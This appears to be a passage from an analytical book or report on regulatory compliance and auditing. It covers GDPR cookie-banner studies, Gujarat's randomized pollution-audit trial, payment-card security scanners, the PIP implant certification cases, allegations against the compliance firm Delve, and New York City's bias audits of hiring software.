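In September 2019 Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent banners from the five most common platforms on 680 popular British websites. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020) reports that only 11.8% of the websites met the researchers' three minimum conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes were ticked in advance. Half the websites had no button for refusing everything, and a third treated actions such as scrolling or merely visiting the site as consent.

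The typical banner that listed its advertisers and other data recipients named 315. Where there were descriptions, they averaged about 8,000 words, or half an hour's reading, so it is hard to see how anyone could give informed consent.

On four of the five platforms, at least some website owners had a banner that met the conditions, so the software could produce one. But the set-up programs also let website owners choose implied consent, which was unlawful, even for visitors they knew to be in the EU.

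An experiment in the same paper shows why an owner might prefer the unlawful one. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that showed them different banners during their normal browsing. They were 22 to 23 percentage points more likely to consent when the first page had no "reject all" button. In total, 93% of their interactions never went beyond the first page of the banner. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, so the exact figure may not hold for Europeans, but the experiment was controlled and each person saw every version.

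This changes the cost of compliance in the first section's inequality. Suppose a website has a million European visitors a month, and each one who consents brings in an extra €0.20 of advertising revenue. Hiding the "reject" button adds 220,000 consents, worth €44,000 a month or €528,000 a year. An inspector can spot a missing button at a glance, so d is close to 1. But if the regulator gets round to only one website in a thousand each year, the fine would have to exceed €528 million to make the button worth adding. (The figures for revenue and inspections are invented.)

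A banner that looks lawful can also record a choice the visitor didn't make. Matte and colleagues compared what visitors clicked with the consent string in their browsers. Of 1,426 European websites that used the industry scheme, 141 registered consent before the visitor had made any choice. The researchers tested 560 websites more closely and found 27 that stored consent after the visitor had refused. Of the 560, 54% had at least one suspected violation, most often options selected in advance.

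The 27 websites are a small minority, but they are the hardest for a regulator to catch because the fault does not appear on the screen. The version of the scheme in use at the time also let platforms save a visitor's choice in a shared cookie, and 20 websites recorded consent there after the visitor had refused. Any other website in the scheme could then have relied on that consent.

### Banners in recent audits

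The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues is much larger, covering 254,148 websites in 31 countries. Two-thirds had a banner. Of those banners, 88% had an "accept" button on the first page and 45% had a "reject" button, which was usually less conspicuous. Only 15% met the minimum conditions, which were somewhat stricter than in 2020 because the two buttons now had to be about equally prominent. The two overall rates are therefore not directly comparable. In Britain, 21% of banners passed the stricter test, which suggests some improvement on the 11.8% found in 2020, although the earlier figure covers only five platforms.

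A banner can pass this test and still be unlawful, because the test does not cover whether the website starts tracking before the visitor answers or whether it obeys a refusal. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of cookie banners from 2024, which found that 72% of websites broke at least one GDPR requirement.

The results vary widely between platforms, as the figures from 2025 show.

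| Platform | Share of all platform banners | Banners meeting the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Usercentrics | 17% | 17% |
| CookieYes | 12% | 8% |
| OneTrust | 8% | 41% |
| Osano | 7% | 4% |
| Shopify | 1% | 65% |
| tarteaucitron | 1% | 54% |

A website's choice of platform accounted for 18% of the variation in compliance, while whether the national regulator had issued guidance accounted for less than 1%. Some of that 18% may arise because owners who care about the law pick stricter products. But Shopify runs online shops and supplies the banner with them, so its high score is probably due largely to the default settings.

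The consent banner is another credence good, because a shopkeeper who buys one has little way of knowing whether it is lawful. Vendors commonly tell customers that installing it will make them compliant. The market has not corrected this, since the two most popular consent platforms rank well below several smaller ones. Regulators have mostly pursued website owners, although one correction to a large vendor's defaults could fix thousands of banners. Some of the online compliance checkers for the EU's AI Act repeat faults of these privacy tools.

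### Fines that arrived years later

Dimova and colleagues reconstructed old banners from web archives to see when they improved. Among 2,479 websites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% in September 2018 to 31% in September 2024. Their method missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Most of the websites that rushed to put up a banner in 2018 therefore gave visitors no real choice, and those that fixed this mostly did so years later, with the two largest increases in 2022 and 2024.

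The French case is the clearest. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, issued a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow its guidelines. Neither the recommendation nor the deadline produced a marked increase in "reject" buttons. On 31 December 2021 the CNIL penalised Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Google's fine was €150 million, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). By March 2022 about 16% more French websites had a "reject" button, and another 22% added one by September. Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU.

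France's second compliance date, in March 2021, therefore passed with little visible effect, but a fine less than a year later seems to have had a large effect. Most of the websites that changed had not been fined themselves, so they were presumably reacting to the fining of Google and Meta. Studies of American polluters found the same kind of reaction, which was much stronger after a fine than after an inspection. However, the French evidence is only a before-and-after comparison of just 81 websites. Dimova's co-author Vincent Toubiana also works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the result.

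A campaign by noyb, an Austrian privacy group, supports the same conclusion. In May 2021, noyb sent complaints to 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, giving them a chance to fix the faults before it went to a regulator. By August, 42% of them had done so. In Dimova's data, the share of OneTrust banners with a "reject" button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% at the end of 2022. The letters made a penalty more likely for the websites they named, and cost far less than a government inspection.

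The 2025 study appears to contradict this, because it found no effect from fines after accounting for the platform, regulatory guidance and the website's popularity. But it looked at a single period and compared countries that had imposed fines with those that had not. If a French fine leads Google to change its banner everywhere, that comparison will miss much of the effect. Nouwens and colleagues warn against treating their result as proof that fines do not work.

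Denmark, which had early guidance but no recorded fines, had the highest share of "reject" buttons in Dimova's data, at 61%. Across countries, better banners were more closely associated with guidance than with enforcement. That could be because countries that take privacy seriously tend both to issue guidance and to have more careful website owners.

Vendors seem to have contributed little to the improvement. Banners that site owners had built themselves improved at about the same time as those from platforms, and no major platform ever moved all its customers to a lawful design. This is compatible with the large differences between platforms, because a vendor's defaults can affect a banner's initial quality even if the vendor does nothing when the regulator acts.

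### Did firms collect less data?

A better banner is useful only if websites track fewer people without their consent. The earliest evidence is mixed. Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in the amount of tracking between January and June 2018, though 147 websites stopped using tracking software. Matte and colleagues cite research by Libert and others that found 22% fewer third-party cookies after the compliance date but only 2% less third-party content. Advertisers' code was still on the pages, but it stored fewer cookies.

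The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the compliance date, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. Small companies lost the most business, and the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew. By the end of 2018 the overall fall had disappeared, although some effect remained among advertising companies, which regulators were watching most closely. The fall and recovery are consistent with websites cutting back for the deadline and then relaxing.

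Measurements like these can overstate the fall in tracking. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) points out that the programs researchers use to visit websites usually don't click on the consent banner, so they miss the trackers that load only after a visitor consents. In one large public dataset, the number of websites with trackers seems to drop abruptly in May 2018, but the paper attributes this to the measurement.

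The drop is partly real, though. A website that waits for a click before loading its trackers is doing what the law requires, and a visitor who refuses or ignores the banner may benefit. How much tracking this prevents depends on how many people accept. Quantcast, which sells banner software, reported early on that more than 90% did, but few banners had a "reject" button at the time, so that figure is weak evidence of what people wanted.

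The strongest evidence of a lasting change comes from inside firms. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the compliance deadline, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than if they had followed the American trend. This is a good comparison because it measures what firms did and does not depend on a consent banner. However, it covers only one provider's customers, and it does not show whether the missing data was sensitive or whether anyone was safer without it.

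The GDPR made data more expensive to hold, and firms responded by holding less of it. If the estimate is right, this reduction was one of the law's most effective safeguards, even though it was not a product. A firm that deletes old customer records, or never collects them, needs no software to protect them and cannot lose them in a breach.

Some companies left the market. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of those available. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Apps that are gone can no longer collect data, so in a narrow sense this reduced the risk. But many of the apps that developers never released would have been harmless and some would have been popular, and the researchers consider their absence a substantial loss to users. A small developer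 may find it cheaper to leave than to buy either a control or a document, and the simple inequality doesn't include that choice.

### Replacing the banner with a browser signal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a way to make most banners unnecessary. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, people would set their preference once in the browser, and websites would have to obey it. If a visitor refused, a website could not ask again for at least six months.

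The idea is old, but earlier versions were voluntary. A system from 2002 let browsers read a website's privacy policy automatically, but it died out because too few websites took part. Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, sent websites a request not to track the visitor. All the major browsers supported it, but many websites ignored it. A browser signal is a message, like a consent string, so the important part of the proposal is the legal duty to obey it. That duty would also make inspections easier, because a regulator could send the same refusal to 100,000 websites and record which ones loaded trackers anyway, without having to interpret each site's banner.

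The EU's member states have rejected this part of the plan. In June, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* that they intended to delete the article after intensive lobbying. In September, 19 digital rights groups published an open letter asking for the article to be restored, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that left it out. Germany and France had led the opposition, warning of damage to European businesses, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

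Under the member states' version, websites would no longer need consent for cookies that serve any of six purposes, such as counting visitors or measuring advertisements that depend only on the page's content. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), a website would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. People would see fewer banners, partly because websites could do more without asking, and the remaining banners would work much as they do now. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and could still restore the browser signal. It must then negotiate a final text with the member states.

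## Auditors paid by the firms they check: a field experiment, failed certificates and the Delve affair

A regulator can test a cookie banner from its own office, but most safeguards operate inside a company. Laws and customers therefore often rely on a third-party auditor, whom the company usually chooses and pays. The company wants a clean report, and an auditor who refuses to give one may lose the client. The effect of this conflict of interest is hard to measure because the auditor's report is often the only record of the conditions it describes. An experiment in western India avoided this problem by measuring the same thing twice.

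### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator by 15 February. The safeguards were strict on paper. No auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

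Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking all the samples at a textile factory and having a laboratory analyse them would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of the plants, the control group, hired their auditors as before. For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

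- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the full set of measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

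Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of control plants, whose auditors did not know this might happen.

For suspended particles, which come out of boiler chimneys, auditors at control plants reported that only 7% of readings were over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. The auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the engineers' readings were in that band. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors had made up readings just below the limit because it was cheaper than measuring anything.

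The table covers all eight pollutants and uses percentages calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Readings over the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 16% | 33% |
| When engineers repeated them | 44% | 39% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported roughly a third as many violations as the engineers found, while assigned auditors reported about 85% as many. The reforms therefore more than doubled d, the chance that a checker exposes a firm that is only pretending to comply. False reports of compliance became about 80% less likely, but assigned auditors still reported too many particle readings just under the limit.

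The reforms changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid from the pool.

### From honest reports to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by Duflo and colleagues' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The reduction came mainly from cleaner waste water, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers capped a few very high readings at control plants, the overall estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

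The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where they exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where they exceeded it by less than 50%. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so better auditing gave it little reason to cut its pollution.

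Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, figures they call far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus can't have been enough by itself, because taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, and the best rate of pay was only 17,500 rupees higher than the worst. Auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence. Without repeat visits, higher pay would just have made inventing measurements more profitable.

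In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide. Software now assigns auditors to plants, which pay a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also credits the trial with prompting the adoption. Whether the permanent scheme kept the repeat visits and the bonus is less clear. Without them, a plant could still pay its assigned auditor on the side.

India's national government has since copied part of the idea. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors but leave the fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Two law students, in Law and Other Things' *The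 Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, object that this makes the private audit merely advisory. That depends on what the official does, since one who repeats the measurements does much the same job as the engineers in the trial. The students object more persuasively that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, so people living near a plant cannot compare a report with what they see coming out of it.

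### A flawed shop and six security scanners

Online shops that take card payments also choose and pay the company that checks their security. Visa, Mastercard and other major card companies created a council that sets security standards for anyone who handles card data. A shop's bank requires evidence that the shop meets these standards. Only the largest shops must have an auditor visit. The others fill in a questionnaire about themselves and hire a company to scan their website remotely every three months.

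Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanners on a working online shop they had built with 35 deliberate security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the council's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies as an ordinary customer would. Four were on the council's approved list, and the other two sold the same kind of scan without approval. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the company insisted on and asked for another.

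All six companies ended up certifying the shop.

| Scanner | On approved list | Price per year | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 | 17 | 18 |
| 4 (uses scanner 1's system) | Yes | $495 | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 25 |

Even the best scanner left seven flaws, all of which the rules required the shop to fix. For instance, the shop still sent customers' login details without encryption, and its login page let an attacker send commands to the database.

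Some of these failures are forgivable, because certain flaws are difficult to find from outside. Four general-purpose website scanners that the researchers tried missed most of the same ones. But five of the six companies found flaws that should have meant automatic failure and certified the shop anyway. All six noticed, for example, that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two insisted on a repair. Better technology would not have solved that problem. As Rahaman and colleagues point out, a company that scans strictly may lose frustrated customers to a more lenient one.

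Customers could not have judged a scanner's strictness by its price, since the $250 scanner required more repairs than the $2,995 one. They also can't easily look up which scanner is best, because some of the contracts forbid customers to publish test results. The researchers had to hide the companies' names for the same reason. These contracts help keep scans a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't readily judge even after purchase.

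Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real websites that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw serious enough to disqualify them. The most common flaw was a missing check on code loaded from other companies' servers, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit, but 14% of the sites failed to protect sensitive information with encryption. The researchers had to assume that these sites had passed a scan, because few shops publish their status. Some may have passed and then become less secure.

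The questionnaire does not fill the gap. A scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most thorough version, so the bank has to trust the shop on the rest.

The council tests scanners on a test site with security flaws before approving them, and it told the researchers that it keeps changing the test so that companies cannot learn the answers. But a scanning company knows when it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was in the laboratory. After approval, the council relies on customer feedback to decide which scanners to warn or remove, and a shop that passed easily has little reason to complain.

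The study is small, and the scanners may have improved since the 2019 tests. But the study is a controlled test with a known right answer, which is rare in research on auditing.

### The certificate for PIP's breast implants

The checkers in Gujarat and in the card industry were at least supposed to examine what mattered, but the one used by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) denied that this was its job. EU law requires makers of many medical devices to get approval from a notified body, a private organisation authorised by an EU state and paid by the manufacturer. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified that PIP's breast implants conformed to safety rules. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone, which was cheaper and more dangerous than the medical kind.

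Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* reported that about 300,000 women had received these implants. Regulators found that about a quarter of the implants that were later removed had ruptured. The share among all the implants may be lower, because women with symptoms were presumably more likely to have them removed. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had had their implants removed by late 2013, though health officials did not think the gel was toxic or caused cancer.

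TÜV said that its task was only to inspect the manufacturing process. Lawyers for patients and distributors complained that it had never checked the implants, although it could have tested samples or made unannounced visits. TÜV inspected PIP once a year, and a police investigation found that employees removed the evidence of the cheaper gel before each inspection. In 2013 a court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

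Civil courts have given different answers on whether TÜV should have noticed, as the table shows. The table draws on CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, FDAnews, Mezher's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017), a news report by Hielard and Taix (2018), and TÜV's own statements.

| Date | Court | Ruling on TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | French court of first instance | Liable, and must begin to pay compensation |
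| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence Court of Appeal | Not liable, because it had no duty to take samples or test implants |
| February 2017 | European Court of Justice | No general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or read business records |
| October 2018 | Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling overturned and retrial ordered |
| January 2021 | Versailles Court of Appeal (similar proceedings) | Not in breach of its duties |
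| May 2021 | Paris Court of Appeal | Negligent |

After the 2015 ruling, hundreds of women faced having to repay damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

However, the European court also held that once a notified body has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court of Cassation relied on this in 2018. As the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains, a TÜV company had stated that it had checked PIP's records of raw materials, and the judges held that it should then have investigated further.

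The qualification is sensible, but it could have a perverse effect. If the duty to look closely begins only when there are warning signs, a notified body that looks less will find fewer of them. A body that had never claimed to read the purchasing records might have been easier to defend. Similarly, American managers who admit to weak financial controls fare worse in court than those who say nothing.

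In TÜV's defence, PIP set out to deceive it, and a determined fraud can fool a careful auditor. French criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* stresses that the Versailles judges accepted that TÜV had been unaware of any problem and could not be blamed for making no unannounced visits. That is a reasonable view of what the law required, but it also shows how little a patient could learn from the certificate. PIP's staff could prepare the factory and its paperwork for an annual visit, but would have found it much harder to prepare an implant that an inspector had bought from a distributor.

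In the laboratory experiment on credence goods, liability worked because sellers could not provide an insufficient service. In the PIP case, by contrast, patients were still arguing in court over what the certifier's service was supposed to include more than a decade after the scandal broke.

### SOC 2 reports and compliance automation

Large businesses ask prospective software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's attestation on the supplier's security controls, such as who can open customer data and how quickly departing employees lose access. One type of report covers the design of the controls on a single day, while another covers whether they worked over a period of months, which is closer to a test of the controls in use.

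No law requires a SOC 2 report. Large customers ask for one before they sign a contract, usually one from the past year, and a supplier without it may lose the sale. Vendors advertise on this basis. In June 2026 the compliance company Scytale put up billboards and drove a truck with an LED screen around New York during a technology festival. The message, reported by Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI*, was that your prospect has just asked for SOC 2 and you don't have it. (An advertising campaign shows what vendors think will sell, not how many deals fail for this reason.)

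Preparing for a compliance audit used to involve months of spreadsheets and screenshots. Compliance automation software is meant to shorten that work. It connects to a company's cloud accounts, collects evidence about their settings, supplies draft policies and passes everything to an auditor. This can improve security, because a program that checks every night whether the customer database is encrypted is a better control than an auditor who asks about it once a year. But a company can also use the same software just to produce the documents, without putting the controls in place.

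### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up, founded in 2023, that sells compliance automation. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and advertised that its AI could make a company compliant in days. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused it of selling fake compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer worked at a company that used the product and compared notes with people at other customers. The account below is their side of a dispute.

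In December 2025 a few hundred of Delve's customers received an email claiming that the company had left their confidential audit reports in a spreadsheet anybody could open, and that the reports were fraudulent. The anonymous investigation alleges that Delve generated identical reports for all its clients. It says Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent person had looked at the evidence, and that audit firms then signed them. If so, the reports broke a basic rule of the accounting profession, that an auditor must design the tests and reach the conclusions independently of the company under audit and its suppliers.

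The account of the writer's own company is more detailed. deepdelver alleges that Delve's platform supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, a standard list of ten risks, and three invented security incidents to stand in for an exercise. Staff only had to click to accept them. Most of the connections to other software were allegedly forms for uploading screenshots. A public web page listed the company's security measures before anyone there had done any work. One of them was a rehearsal of data recovery, which the company never carried out. (GitLab, which lost its database in 2017, had skipped the same test.)

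According to the writer, Delve denied everything when customers asked about the leak and blamed jealous competitors for the claims. It had earlier assured the writer's company that no customer had ever failed an audit and that no auditor had objected to its process.

These are serious accusations, and nobody can put questions to their source. The writer is an unhappy customer who may have other motives, and who also criticizes a rival of Delve's. The article links to the leaked reports, so readers can check the claim about identical text. But identical text would not prove fraud, because companies that use the same software may well have the same controls, and auditors routinely reuse standard wording. The claim that the conclusions came first is much more damaging, and harder to establish from the finished reports. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should show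 who tested what, on which day, and what they found. Nobody can treat an accusation of this kind as fact until a court or a professional body upholds it.

The writer's admissions are in some ways more informative than the accusations, because they count against the writer. The company knew that the policies it adopted were inaccurate and that it would "technically be lying" to anyone who read them, but it adopted them anyway because rewriting them would have taken a week. It also won business with the help of the inaccurate web page. The company needed the certificate and had a fair idea of what it was getting, so it was not simply a victim of a credence good.

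The price was also a clue, as it had been in Gujarat. Delve allegedly first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor. The lower price also included a second certification and a 200-hour attempt to break into the company's systems. Even if all $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. The writer says the company received only an automated scan.

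### Certificates that no law put a date on

There was no legal deadline behind what allegedly happened at Delve. Companies need their SOC 2 reports at different times, so thousands of them don't compete for the same auditors around a common date. The card companies' scans are also a private requirement, repeated every quarter. If certificates without substance can spread under these conditions, it doesn't take a compliance date to produce them. It is enough that a firm needs the certificate, pays the checker, and deals with people who rarely examine the evidence behind it.

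Gujarat provides stronger evidence because the reform did not change the legal deadline, which was 15 February for both groups of plants. Changing who chose and paid the auditors, and checking their work, removed about four-fifths of the false passes. More time would probably have achieved little, since auditors who are not paid enough to take samples will not take them if given longer.

Deadlines may still affect audit quality. The trial did not vary the date, so it cannot show whether a rush would have made the audits worse. A waiting customer also creates a deadline. According to the Delve article, the salesperson gave the company 24 hours to accept the offer, and the company wanted to get the job done and move on. A law with a fixed date puts many firms in that position at once, including some that would never otherwise have sought a certificate.

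Remedies like Gujarat's are harder to apply to SOC 2, because no regulator has the power to assign the auditors. The customers who ask for the reports are the natural group to do it instead, since they lose data if a supplier's security is poor and so want an accurate report more than the supplier does. A group of large customers could require each supplier to pay a set fee into a pool, choose the auditor at random from a list, and pay a second firm to repeat some of the tests. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A single customer is unlikely to set this up alone, since it would do all the work while the supplier's other customers shared the benefit.

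The card companies have already solved that problem of organisation, because their council acts for all of them. The council could start assigning shops to scanners at random now. It could also do what three university researchers did for $1,198, and send each approved scanner a flawed shop under an invented name.

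## New York City's bias audits: an early AI audit duty with a fixed date

New York City requires employers to publish the results of private audits that test hiring software for unequal treatment by sex and race. By contrast, few online shops publish the results of their security scans, so customers can't check them. The City Council passed the audit requirement, Local Law 144, in November 2021, with a start date of January 1, 2023. No other government had yet ordered independent bias audits of commercial AI systems.

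### What employers have to do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees up for promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

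Employers had more than a year to prepare, but for most of that time they could not know what an audit had to calculate. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge, proposed its first rules in September 2022, a little over three months before the law was due to start. It revised them in December, after a public hearing, issued the final version in April 2023, and began to enforce the law on July 5. One revision replaced the average score with the median in the formula for tools that score candidates. An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said this change caused delays and extra work.

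### From hiring records to an impact ratio

An auditor normally starts with the tool's past results for real applicants and calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool puts through to the next stage. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

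US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues stress in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard. The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With 180 applicants, a gap at least as wide as the one in the example would occur by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated men and women alike. Combined groups are often much smaller. In one of the city's illustrations, a tool that rates applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33, but the group has only 12 people, and one more high score would raise the ratio to about 0.44.

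For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers rarely interview half their applicants. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, women could score above the median as often as men, which would keep the published ratio close to 1, and still hardly ever get an interview.

The rules let several employers share an audit based on their combined records, which can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. At each employer, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6. In the combined records, the tools selected 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.

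The calculation excludes applicants who do not state their sex or race. In another of the city's examples, black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, and 250 people are excluded. If only 22 of those were black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the tools in real audits could fall below 0.8 in the same way.

Even a precise ratio does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A computer that tossed a coin for each applicant would score close to 1 in a large enough sample. The audit also does not have to cover age, disability or religion, so it could completely miss a system that automatically rejects older applicants. The first federal settlement over bias in a hiring algorithm, for $365,000 in 2023, involved such a system (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

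The law also doesn't set a pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that employers need not take any specific action on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

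In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit and 12 had a notice.

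The sample leans towards professional jobs because the researchers chose mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by email. A more important problem lies in the law itself, since an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has violated it. The employer might not use a hiring tool at all, might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, might have decided that the law does not apply to its tool, or might have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", and because of it they could count only the employers that had complied.

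The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other findings. An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a writing test 30% each, therefore needs an audit. Another employer could use the same software but give the score 40%, the interview 40% and the test 20%. It would not need an audit, provided it never lets the score overrule the other findings. The software may be equally biased in both cases, and an applicant cannot see the weights.

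Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Civil society groups had warned the city that employers would use the word "substantially" to exempt themselves.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, since publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to federal regulators and to applicants who want to sue. American managers who admit to weak financial controls similarly make a later case against themselves easier. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and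 one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are as a whole.

### Auditors without data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well, between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aims, but few thought it worked. The sample is too small to establish how common a practice is, but the interviews contain information that a published table of ratios does not.

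The most common difficulty was getting the data. The employer is responsible for the audit, but the software company often holds the records and may refuse to share them or cite a confidentiality agreement. Some employers had never asked applicants about sex or race, and a few believed this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors from guessing these details, but interviewees said some still inferred them from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

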